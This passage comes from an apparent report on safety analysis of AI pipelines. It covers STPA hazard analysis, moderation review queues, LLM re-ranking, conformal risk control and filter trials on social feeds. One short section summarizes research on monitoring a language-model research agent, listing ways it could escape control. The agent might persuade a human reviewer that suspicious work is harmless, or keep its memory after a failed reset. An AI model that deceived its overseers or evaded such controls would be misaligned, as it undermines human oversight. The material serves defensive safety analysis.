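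Small models seem to hold more information about the mistake than their answers reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, and it found the right step in 48% of short transcripts. The model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time, though the classifier had the advantage of learning from labeled examples.

Part of the difficulty may come from assuming that each failure has one correct explanation. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 transcripts and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one.

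In and colleagues argue that tests with a single right answer therefore make models look worse than they are. They ran each model three times and compared its ranking of the suspicious steps with the experts' combined ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer transcripts and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies worked even better. But ranking suspicious steps is easier than naming the decisive one, so the results do not show that the models could name it reliably. Some of the disagreement may come from experts who overlooked a mistake or used a stricter definition of one.

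Even with complete information, some failures have no single cause. Suppose a search agent returns an outdated price list and a writing agent fails to check its date. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the wrong answer, so a substitution test would identify both agents as causes. Similarly, the 210 extra harmful views in the two-by-two example disappear if either the filter's misses are no more appealing than other harmful posts or the ranker stops favoring appealing posts. No measurement can determine how many of the 210 are due to the filter and how many to the ranker, so a team is better off comparing what it would take to change each one.

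## Hazard analysis of the whole system

Hazard analysis aims to find the ways a system could cause harm while its design is still easy to change. It can begin with a design on paper, before engineers have built a pipeline whose output they can measure.

### Accidents in which every part works

Traditional methods trace accidents to parts that fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one part at a time, list the ways it can fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backward to the failures that could combine to cause it, often estimating the probability of each. If one filter misses 10% of harmful posts and a second misses 5%, engineers using a simple fault tree would multiply the two rates and get a 0.5% chance that a harmful post passes both. That figure is correct only if the filters' errors are independent.

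The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that methods that break a system into parts assume the parts operate independently and behave the same way together as they do alone. These methods also assume that there are no feedback loops and that engineers can study interactions two at a time. AI pipelines often violate these assumptions. For example, a ranker that learns from the clicks it causes is part of a feedback loop, and some sets of three agent updates are unsafe together even though every pair is safe.

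The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how an accident can happen without a broken part. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

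Slides from 2018 on the website of INCOSE, a systems engineering association, use the lander to distinguish safety from reliability. A filter that often breaks down and blocks every post is unreliable, but it lets no harmful posts through. A ranker that always promotes the most engaging post is completely reliable and can still be dangerous.

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. For example, if every airline chose the best landing times for its own flights, too many planes might reach Heathrow at 5 p.m., so air traffic controllers keep them a minimum distance apart. Engineers use Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to look for ways such control could be inadequate, whether or not a part fails.

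Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that the older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. But they advocate the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes STPA more modestly, as similar to fault tree analysis but with a broader range of scenarios.

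### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A small social feed can show how STPA works. The people who write posts are the generator. A filter scores each new post, removes those that score 0.80 or more, and flags those between 0.60 and 0.80 for a moderation team. Flagged posts stay up until the team reviews them. A ranker promotes the posts that draw the most reactions.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here, readers could lose money by believing a false post, and honest authors could lose their audience. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. This feed has two:

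- H1: a harmful post reaches many people.
- H2: a harmless post stays hidden.

"The filter misses a post" would be a poor choice of hazard because it names only one possible cause and could lead the analysts to overlook the ranker and the moderation team. A hazard should also be something the designers can influence. The platform can limit how many people see the false bank rumor, but whether the rumor starts a run on the bank depends partly on how the bank responds.

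Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "no harmful post may reach many people." A second constraint applies when the first fails. If a harmful post does reach many people, the system must detect this and stop the post from spreading further.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. The table gives the same information.

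| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Remove a post; flag a post for review | The text of each new post |
| Ranker | Promote a post | Replies, forwards and other reactions |
| Moderation team | Set the filter's thresholds; remove, clear or demote a post; suspend an account | Flagged posts, oldest first |

Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the diagram can expose flaws. In this one, the ranker has no information about which posts are awaiting review, and the moderators cannot tell which flagged posts are spreading fastest.

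### Unsafe actions and the scenarios behind them

In the third step, the analysts ask when each control action could lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller fails to act when it should, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues for too long or stops too soon. Each entry has to state the circumstances, because an action that was always unsafe would not belong in the design.

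| Type | Unsafe action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The filter does not flag a cleared post after its author edits it into a false rumor | H1 | The filter must check every edited post again |
| Wrongly given | The filter removes the bank's denial while the rumor is spreading | H1, H2 | The filter must not remove a correction from the organization that a rumor is about |
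| Wrong time or order | The ranker promotes a flagged post before its review is complete | H1 | The ranker must not promote a flagged post until the team clears it |
| Wrong duration | The team's demotion of a false post ends after 24 hours, while people are still sharing it | H1 | A demotion must last until the team lifts it |

Leveson and Thomas state that these four types are provably complete, but the types cover only the actions in the diagram. An analysis that leaves out a controller, such as an advertiser who can pay to promote a post, will therefore miss everything that controller might do.

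The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Take the ranker promoting a post before its review is complete. The bank rumor scores 0.74, so the filter flags it at noon, when it has had 100 views. Frightened people reply, the ranker promotes the post, and its total views double every 20 minutes. The team aims to review posts within four hours, and removes this one at 4 p.m. By then it has had

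100 × 2¹² = 409,600 views

The filter, the ranker and the team all met their specifications. If the review had taken two hours, the total would have been only 6,400, so the ranker's speed determines how fast the team needs to be. Tests of the filter's recall or the moderators' accuracy would not reveal this dependence.

An article by Google engineers that USENIX, a computing association, published gives four places to look for causes:

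- **The controller.** The ranker has no rule about posts awaiting review.
- **Its feedback.** The ranker has such a rule, but the feed labels posts "live" whether or not a review is pending.
- **The path from the controller to what it controls.** The team demotes the post, but the instruction never takes effect, much as in Facebook's demotion bug.
- **The thing it controls.** The team removes the post, but people go on sharing screenshots of it.

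Each repair then needs its own analysis. If the ranker has to hold back flagged posts, it may keep holding an accurate report about a bank after the team has cleared it. The repair would prevent some cases of H1, but this new unsafe action would create cases of H2.

### What STPA has found at Google and in AI systems

The Google engineers describe a real failure from 2021 with the same structure. A program at Google reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a much smaller quota. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody was notified. When the smaller quota took effect, it caused a major outage.

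A part did fail in this case, since the usage figure was false. But engineers had paid more attention to the program that set the quotas than to the data it received. According to the article, STPA often reveals this pattern and has found hundreds of scenarios in Google's systems before they caused an outage.

Researchers have more recently begun to apply the method to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned it into a set of guidelines for AI developers. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analyzed a proposed arrangement in which an AI company uses a language-model agent for research and monitors it to stop it from leaking the company's code. The causes Mylius found included:

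- a human reviewer whom the agent persuades that suspicious work is harmless
- commercial pressure that delays a shutdown
- a software bug that leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset
- the lack of any check that the reset worked

Only the third cause is a conventional component failure. Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed these causes. The analysis covered a published sketch, not a system in use, so it shows that STPA can produce plausible scenarios for such a system, but not how many of them would occur.

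Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that hazards can arise even when every AI model operates as its developers trained it to. They compiled prompts to help engineers find such hazards, but the prompts are for a single, simple control loop. They leave systems with several AI agents to future work.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, studied a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in it, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. They then designed safeguards for three of the hazards and analyzed the safeguards too. Their first plan included a dashboard for monitoring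 the system, but they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it.

Several 2026 papers extend STPA. *RL-STPA* adapts it to systems trained by reinforcement learning. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* derives a constraint that safeguards must always match the abilities of the model in use. The system must detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes using STPA to find dangerous combinations of tools and then enforcing rules about where data may go, much like the contract for the salary agent.

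### The cost, and help from language models

STPA can produce a great deal of paperwork. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a system with 5 components and 20 control actions. With four types of unsafe action for each control action and four types of scenario for each unsafe action, the analysts could have to write

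20 × 4 = 80 unsafe actions

80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios

The small feed has eight control actions, so its analysis could have to cover 32 unsafe actions and 128 scenarios. Each control action adds 16 scenarios by Raeisdanaei and colleagues' own arithmetic, so the total grows in proportion to the number of control actions, although they warn of exponential growth. The number of control actions can rise quickly if each new component controls several others.

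The effort can still be worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment was made in hindsight, but one major outage can easily cost more than the engineers' time.

Language models can do much of the writing in a hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues generated their list of hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft braking system, an example from the *STPA Handbook*. People familiar with STPA rated 78% of the unsafe actions and 98% of the scenarios as correct and useful. In two earlier studies with older models, about half or less of the output was correct.

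The 98% figure is hard to take at face value. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned hazards from other examples that the researchers had included in the prompt, and the raters approved all 22. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The handbook may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Neither percentage measures how many important scenarios the model left out.

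Omissions could be substantial, because models differ greatly in how many unsafe actions they list. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five models analyze a car's emergency brakes, a medical pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The range was this wide even though ordinary software created an entry for every control action and every type of unsafe action. But the model had first proposed the control structure, and a model that lists few control actions gets few entries to fill in.

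Tetteh and colleagues also warn that models can cite safety standards that do not exist and write constraints that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe." On 20 requests meant to provoke such faults, a list of 21 specific rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05.

A model can list a thousand hazards in minutes, but people still have to decide which ones matter, even if the list is perfect. Hong and colleagues worry that developers will rely too heavily on the model, and that those without safety training will do a more superficial analysis.

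### When no organization sees the whole chain

To draw a control structure, analysts need to know what every part of the system does. In many AI products nobody knows this, because different organizations run different parts. Neumann and Singh (2026) therefore argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors should examine the cascade, meaning how effects build up as components act on one another's output. The cascade also involves the organizations behind the components, each of which usually sees and controls only its own part.

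The main example is an imaginary support chatbot at a company. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies all this as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis. A passing remark about stress ends up as a formal report, even though each component responded reasonably to its input.

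According to Neumann and Singh, current audits fall mainly into two groups. Some test a model or a single component and miss its interactions with other components. Others test the finished application and may detect a bad result without identifying its cause.

The small feed would have the same problem if the platform rented its filter from one company and hired another to review posts. The filter company would know which posts it flagged, the reviewers would know that they took four hours, and the platform would know how fast posts spread. An audit could find nothing wrong with the filter, and an audit of the feed could find that harmful posts had large audiences, but it would take information from all three companies to work out that the reviews were too slow for the ranker.

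Neumann and Singh propose research into how to trace data from one component to the next, test different configurations, and study how each organization understands its role. They also suggest methods from systems theory. STPA is a natural candidate because its diagrams can include companies and regulators as controllers.

Their paper presents an argument and a research agenda, but they have not yet carried out such an audit. An audit would also require companies to share information that they may prefer to keep private, sometimes for good reason. Publishing a model's safety instructions, for example, could help people get around them. Neumann and Singh suggest limited disclosure as a compromise, but do not work out who would receive the information or who could require companies to provide it.

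### A list of possibilities without probabilities

STPA's main weakness is that it does not establish how likely any scenario is. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail. The list for the small feed would therefore give an edited post and a slow review the same weight, even if slow reviews caused a thousand times as many harmful views. Each entry is linked to a loss, so a team can start with the most serious losses, but a serious loss may be extremely unlikely.

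There are also reasons to distrust probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random the way worn-out parts do. They describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one dangerous malfunction in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Mylius adds that for severe risks from advanced AI, where data are scarce, expert judgment may be the best guide available.

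That defense is weaker for a social feed, which produces huge amounts of data. A platform could use STPA to decide what to look for and then count how often it happens. For example, it could take a random sample of flagged posts that turned out to be harmful and check how many views each received before review. If they typically received 50, faster reviews would achieve little, but if a few posts each received hundreds of thousands, holding flagged posts back could be worth the delay to harmless ones. Past records are much less useful for scenarios that have not happened yet, such as scammers discovering that they can edit a post after moderators have cleared it.

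## Design changes that limit amplification

A platform can reduce amplification without a more accurate filter by changing which posts people review, adding a check after ranking, or altering what the ranker optimizes. It can also set a statistical limit on the final output or train the components together. Developers of language-model systems can make closely similar changes by selecting less greedily among answers or fuzzing a checker before training. All of these changes have drawbacks, and researchers have tested only some of them on real users.

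### Reviewing posts by expected harmful views

Many platforms automatically remove posts that score above one threshold, keep posts that score below a lower one, and send those in between to human reviewers (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). In mid-2023 Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. With so few reviewers, the order in which they review posts matters a great deal.

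The simplest way to account for reach is to multiply a post's probability of harm by its expected views. A post with a 5% chance of being harmful and 10,000 expected views has 500 expected harmful views. One with a 30% chance and 100 expected views has only 30, yet a queue sorted by probability of harm alone would put it first. The Twitter simulation of hate speech review used a similar priority score.

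Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, describe three existing rules.

| Where it comes from | Priority of a post |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Probability of a violation |
| Meta | Probability × views in the last period |
| A simulator of Meta's review system | Probability × predicted remaining views |

Even review rules that consider reach can waste reviews. Suppose a text post and a video arrive every hour, both equally likely to violate policy, and a reviewer can check one post an hour. The text post will get 2,000 views an hour for five hours. The video will get 3,000 views in its first hour, then either stop or get 6,000 an hour for four more hours, with equal probability. The video leads on both recent views and expected total views (15,000 to 10,000), so the reviewer always checks the video, and each text post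 gets its full 10,000 views.

The reviewer would do better to wait an hour and see which videos become popular. If the reviewer checks those and spends the remaining time on new text posts, every video gets 3,000 views before anyone acts, and half the text posts get 10,000. The average falls from 10,000 to 8,000 unreviewed views per hour.

Gocmen and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, turn this idea into a practical formula:

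priority = probability × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped at γ)

The cap, γ, stops a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the queue. If such a post takes off, its recent views will move it up the queue. In simulations using the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, this rule reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with the existing rules. It could also match the two reach-based rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. A version given the actual future views did much better, so uncertain forecasts limit how much any such rule can achieve.

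The simulation assigned each video a random probability of violating the rules, unrelated to its views, so harmful videos had no advantage in reach. If harmful posts spread further than harmless ones with the same score, multiplying score by views will underestimate the danger of viral posts. A platform could correct for this by re-estimating the probability as views accumulate.

A reach-based queue also cannot help with a post that never enters it, and a post with a 5% chance of harm may well fall below the lower threshold. Lykouris and Weng propose replacing the fixed thresholds with a rule that sends a post for review if the loss from leaving the decision to the model, added up over the post's lifetime, outweighs the delay the review would cause for other posts.

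Review also has to be fast. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined removals from Facebook pages around the end of 2020 and found that posts usually got most of their engagement before the typical removal time. Viral posts need review at least as quickly as others, but the data suggested they were taken down more slowly. The researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had removed a post.

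### Protecting popular posts from wrongful removal

High reach is a good reason to review a post early, but usually not to delete it on weaker evidence. The comparison of harms behind a threshold for banning advertisers also applies to removing a post, except that both sides now depend on its expected views, V. If p is the probability that the post is harmful, h the harm per view if it is, and g the good per view if it is not, automatic removal is worthwhile when

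p × V × h > (1 − p) × V × g

V appears on both sides, so it cancels. If h is four times g, the threshold is 20% for every post, however popular. The post with a 5% chance of harm should go to a reviewer, because deleting it would be a mistake 19 times out of 20.

There are exceptions in which higher reach justifies acting on weaker evidence. One is when harm grows faster than the number of views, as when a bank rumor starts a panic. Another is when a mistaken intervention does about the same harm at any reach, as when a platform wrongly bans an advertiser.

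The same reasoning applies to posts that the filter has already removed. If a removed post has a 5% chance of being harmless and would have had 10,000 views, the expected loss is 500 views of harmless content, so the post should also rank high in the review queue. Meta has a separate queue for high-impact mistakes, but it needs enough reviewers. The Oversight Board, an independent body that examines Meta's moderation decisions, described a wrongly removed post that entered this queue and was never reviewed. Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers to the queue and had not given the post high priority. Meta restored the post only after the Board chose the case.

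Another of Meta's programs, cross-check, leaves certain flagged posts up until people review them further. According to the Oversight Board, it originally covered posts by users on special lists, and in late 2021 Meta extended it to some posts chosen for their content. This protects important posts from hasty removal, but a harmful post keeps getting views during the review. Holding back promotion until the review is complete, as in the hazard analysis of the small feed, would limit those views.

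Removing more posts automatically is cheaper than hiring reviewers. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its systems needed before removing a post. Meta's Oversight Board found that the company was then less likely to miss violations but more likely to remove acceptable posts about the conflict, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*.

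### Filtering again after ranking

A check that takes too much computation to run on every post may be practical for the few that the ranker selects. In the earlier example of a platform with a million daily posts, 987,330 pass the filter and the ranker shows 9,873 of them, including 28 harmful ones. Suppose a slower, more careful model catches 80% of the remaining harmful posts and wrongly removes 1% of harmless ones.

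| | Second check before ranking | Second check after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 987,330 | 9,873 |
| Harmful posts removed | 240 | 22 |
| Harmless posts removed | 9,870 | 98 |
| Harmful posts still in the feed | About 6 | About 6 |

Checking posts for harm after ranking produces almost the same feed as checking them before, with a hundredth of the work. It also makes far fewer mistakes per harmful post removed, because harmful posts make up a larger share of the posts the ranker selects.

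Carefully checking only the selected posts saves less work in a personalized feed, because the selections for different users together cover many more posts than a single top 1%. A platform could run the careful check once per post, when it reaches, say, 1,000 views, and apply the result for every user. Each post would then get its first 1,000 views before that check.

The calculation assumes that the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If the second model tends to miss the same kinds of posts and catches only 20% of those the first missed, 22 of the 28 stay in the feed. Even a very capable model may not recognize a new rumor as false before anyone has published the facts. A check that looks only at widely seen posts will also miss harm among small audiences, such as recruitment in an extremist group. No check at this stage can restore a harmless post that the first filter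 deleted or a good one that the ranker left out.

### Re-ranking with a language model

The last step can reorder posts instead of removing them. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that shows a language model two items at a time and asks which is more harmful, allowing the answer "none". An item gets a point whenever the model picks it, and the items with the fewest points go first.

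The researchers made lists of 20 YouTube videos, mixing harmful and harmless ones at random, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare their text descriptions. The table shows the average position of the first harmful video when the model was given a few examples of harmful content. A higher number is better.

| Ordering | 2 of 20 videos harmful | 6 of 20 videos harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 | 2.9 |
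| Perspective toxicity scores | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| Language-model comparisons | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| Best possible | 19 | 15 |

The language model beat both classifiers, but its order was far from the best possible. Its advantage depended on the task and the model. On toxic comments, Perspective did considerably better, perhaps because its developer had trained it on the same data. Mistral 7B, a small open model, slightly outperformed OpenAI's classifier on the YouTube lists, while Llama 2 did worse. Current models are much more capable than these, so the results probably underestimate what the method can do now.

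The number of queries grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of 20 has 190 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 380 queries. A list of 50 takes 2,450, whereas a classifier needs only 50.

These experiments measured the order of the lists, not how people would respond to them. Their broad definition of harm included clickbait, celebrity gossip and videos of people playing games. A feed that demoted all of these might lose many users. If it demoted only dangerous posts, the share of harmful items would be far below the 10% to 50% in these tests.

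Some industry evidence suggests that the loss of engagement can be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Platforms can also remove a harmful incentive for only some subjects. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political and social posts, which is a more direct change than the threshold gate proposed for X.

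### Five alternative rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of different rankers. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The extension took the top 30 to 50 items that a platform had selected and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add items before the user saw them.

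The researchers randomly assigned people to the normal feed or one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts and comments with constructive qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third showed political posts that went against party stereotypes, and a fourth showed posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets. The table gives the average effects of all five.

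| Outcome | Change compared with the normal feed |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between supporters of different parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap between feelings toward own party and the other (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |

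The effect on polarization is small, although Stray and colleagues note that 1.5 points equals the average increase in the United States over about two and a half years. The evidence for it is also modest, because the study had ten main outcomes and one of them could easily pass the usual significance test by chance. But an earlier experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. Of the individual rankers, only the news ranker and the one that demoted outrage had a statistically significant effect on polarization, and the study was too small to establish that they worked better than the others.

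The engagement results are more surprising, because outsiders should not have been able to increase the time people spend on X if its own ranker already maximized it. More time on a platform did not mean people liked it better, since they reported slightly worse experiences overall.

The experiment mainly measured attitudes and time spent, so it does not show whether the rankers reduced the amplification of rule-breaking posts. The extension also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing. The effect could be larger if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because writers would have a reason to produce different posts. Some of the team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, according to the organizers' post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

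### A statistical limit on unwanted recommendations

Conformal risk control limits the average share of unwanted items in the final list, even if the ranker is inaccurate. De Toni and colleagues tested it on data from Kuaishou, counting a video as unwanted if the user flagged it.

The platform first chooses the limit, α, such as 2%. It then takes n past users whose flags it knows, called the calibration set, and works out what each would have seen at different filter thresholds. For each threshold it calculates the average share of unwanted videos in these lists. Finally, it picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies

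n/(n + 1) × average share + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The term 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin for the worst case, in which every video in the next user's list is unwanted. With 999 calibration users, the margin adds about 0.1 percentage points.

| Threshold | Average unwanted share | With safety margin | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.20% | 2.30% | No |
| 0.5 | 1.95% | 2.05% | No |
| 0.6 | 1.80% | 1.90% | Yes |
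| 0.7 | 1.20% | 1.30% | Yes |

The platform would choose 0.6. Because the calculation uses lists that have already been through the ranker, it takes account of amplification.

The guarantee mainly assumes that the next user resembles a random member of the calibration set and that a stricter threshold never increases the risk. The second assumption can be false when bad items score well. Suppose a list contains one unwanted video with a score of 5 and three good ones with a score of 1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 removes only the good ones, so the unwanted share rises from 25% to 100%. The usual remedy is to judge each threshold by the worst result at that threshold or any stricter one. In this example, only a threshold that empties the list would then meet a 2% limit.

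De Toni and colleagues tested lists of 20 videos for 5,657 users. The reduction in unwanted videos matched or exceeded the target, but removing videos made the lists shorter and less relevant, so they tried filling the gaps with videos that each user had watched before and not flagged. This preserved more of the lists' quality but meant showing people videos they had already seen.

The replacements also broke the guarantee at first, because the calibration data did not represent what users would see once the system changed their lists. Some people flagged a video only when they saw it a second time. Limiting replacements to videos that people had watched for some time when they first saw them restored the guarantee.

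Feedback loops can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Retraining a ranker on new clicks changes which posts reach the top, and scammers learn which ads get through. If these changes triple the share of unwanted items among those that pass the old threshold, a list calibrated to contain 1.8% unwanted items will contain 5.4%. Regular recalibration helps only if the new data include items that the filter would normally remove. A platform could get this data by letting a small random sample through the filter for paid reviewers to label.

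Like prevalence, the limit is an average, so a few users can be heavily exposed even when it is met. It also controls only what users flag, so a false rumor counts as safe if everyone believes it.

### Training the components together

Components can also learn from the quality of the final output. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SysDPO, a method for systems made of several generative models. SysDPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred output in each pair more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than under the original model.

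SysDPO represents a system as a graph in which arrows show which outputs each model uses. In one application, a person asks for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. A language model writes three captions, and an image model turns each one into a picture. The graph splits the probability of the whole result into factors:

p(captions and pictures) = p(captions | request) × p(picture 1 | caption 1) × p(picture 2 | caption 2) × p(picture 3 | caption 3)

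A preference between two sets of pictures can train both models, even though nobody has rated the captions. If training makes the language model 1.2 times as likely to write the preferred captions, and the image model 1.5 times as likely to draw the preferred pictures from them, the system becomes 1.8 times (1.2 × 1.5) as likely to produce the preferred result.

The researchers tested requests of this kind for 40 visual qualities, such as brightness and coldness.

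| System | Picture sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32% |
| Only the image model trained | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 65% |
| Best of four sequences | 67% |
| Both models trained together | 73% |

The same automatic scorer supplied the training preferences and evaluated the results, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning the scorer's mistakes.

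The other application used two small language models, one to draft an answer and one to improve it. The preference data contained only final answers, so the method used a few likely drafts for each answer and added up their probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo compared the system's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The system won 12.8% of the time without training, 16.6% when each model trained separately, and 19.8% when they trained together. With 193 test questions, the gap between separate and joint training is about six questions, which could easily be chance.

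Joint training addresses a weakness of improving components separately, but it needs a reliable judgment of the final output. If people prefer flattering answers, all the components can learn to flatter. SysDPO's graphs also cannot contain loops, so they leave out the effect of a system's outputs on its later training data. Wang and colleagues did not test SysDPO on a filter and a ranker, and it is uncertain how much it would reduce amplification in a feed.

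### What filtering changed on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials of a filter that hid offensive posts on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. Each trial included 100,000 users, half of whom had the filter.

In the 2022 trial, the filter hid a comment only after a user had reported it and a model had judged that moderators would probably remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%, probably because people had already seen most of them by the time a report arrived. The trial that began in November 2023 scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. Views fell by 95% for offensive posts and by about 70% for offensive comments. Acting before a post spreads evidently matters a great deal, as the Facebook data on removal delays also suggest.

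Nextdoor used Perspective's toxicity scores both to decide what to hide and to count the offensive posts people saw. An offensive post that Perspective missed stayed in the feed and did not count as offensive, so the 95% figure does not mean that the filter caught 95% of offensive posts.

The filter did not significantly change how often people visited, how much they read or how much they wrote in either trial, including how many offensive posts they wrote. One likely reason is that people saw very little offensive content even without the filter. In the later trial, the average person without it saw about 0.09 offensive posts and 0.24 offensive comments in 60 days, as classified by Perspective. The filter reduced that total by about 0.25 items per person, so a large change in behavior would have been surprising.

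The trials could also have missed changes that matter. According to Grüning and Katsaros, the trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. That is about 7% of the average for visits in the later trial. It is about half the average for offensive comments written, because so few people write any. The results are good evidence against a large loss of engagement, but a platform that worries about a 0.5% drop in watch time would want a more precise test.

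If the finding about behavior is right, hiding offensive posts does not reduce how many are written, so the filter has to keep working indefinitely. People may keep writing them because they don't know that anyone has hidden their posts. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study on Facebook in which people wrote fewer rule-breaking comments after the platform removed one of theirs and notified them, but not after it hid one without telling them. They suggest combining the filter with a notice to the person who wrote the post, which neither trial tested. A notice might discourage some people, but it would also let a scammer see immediately which posts get through.
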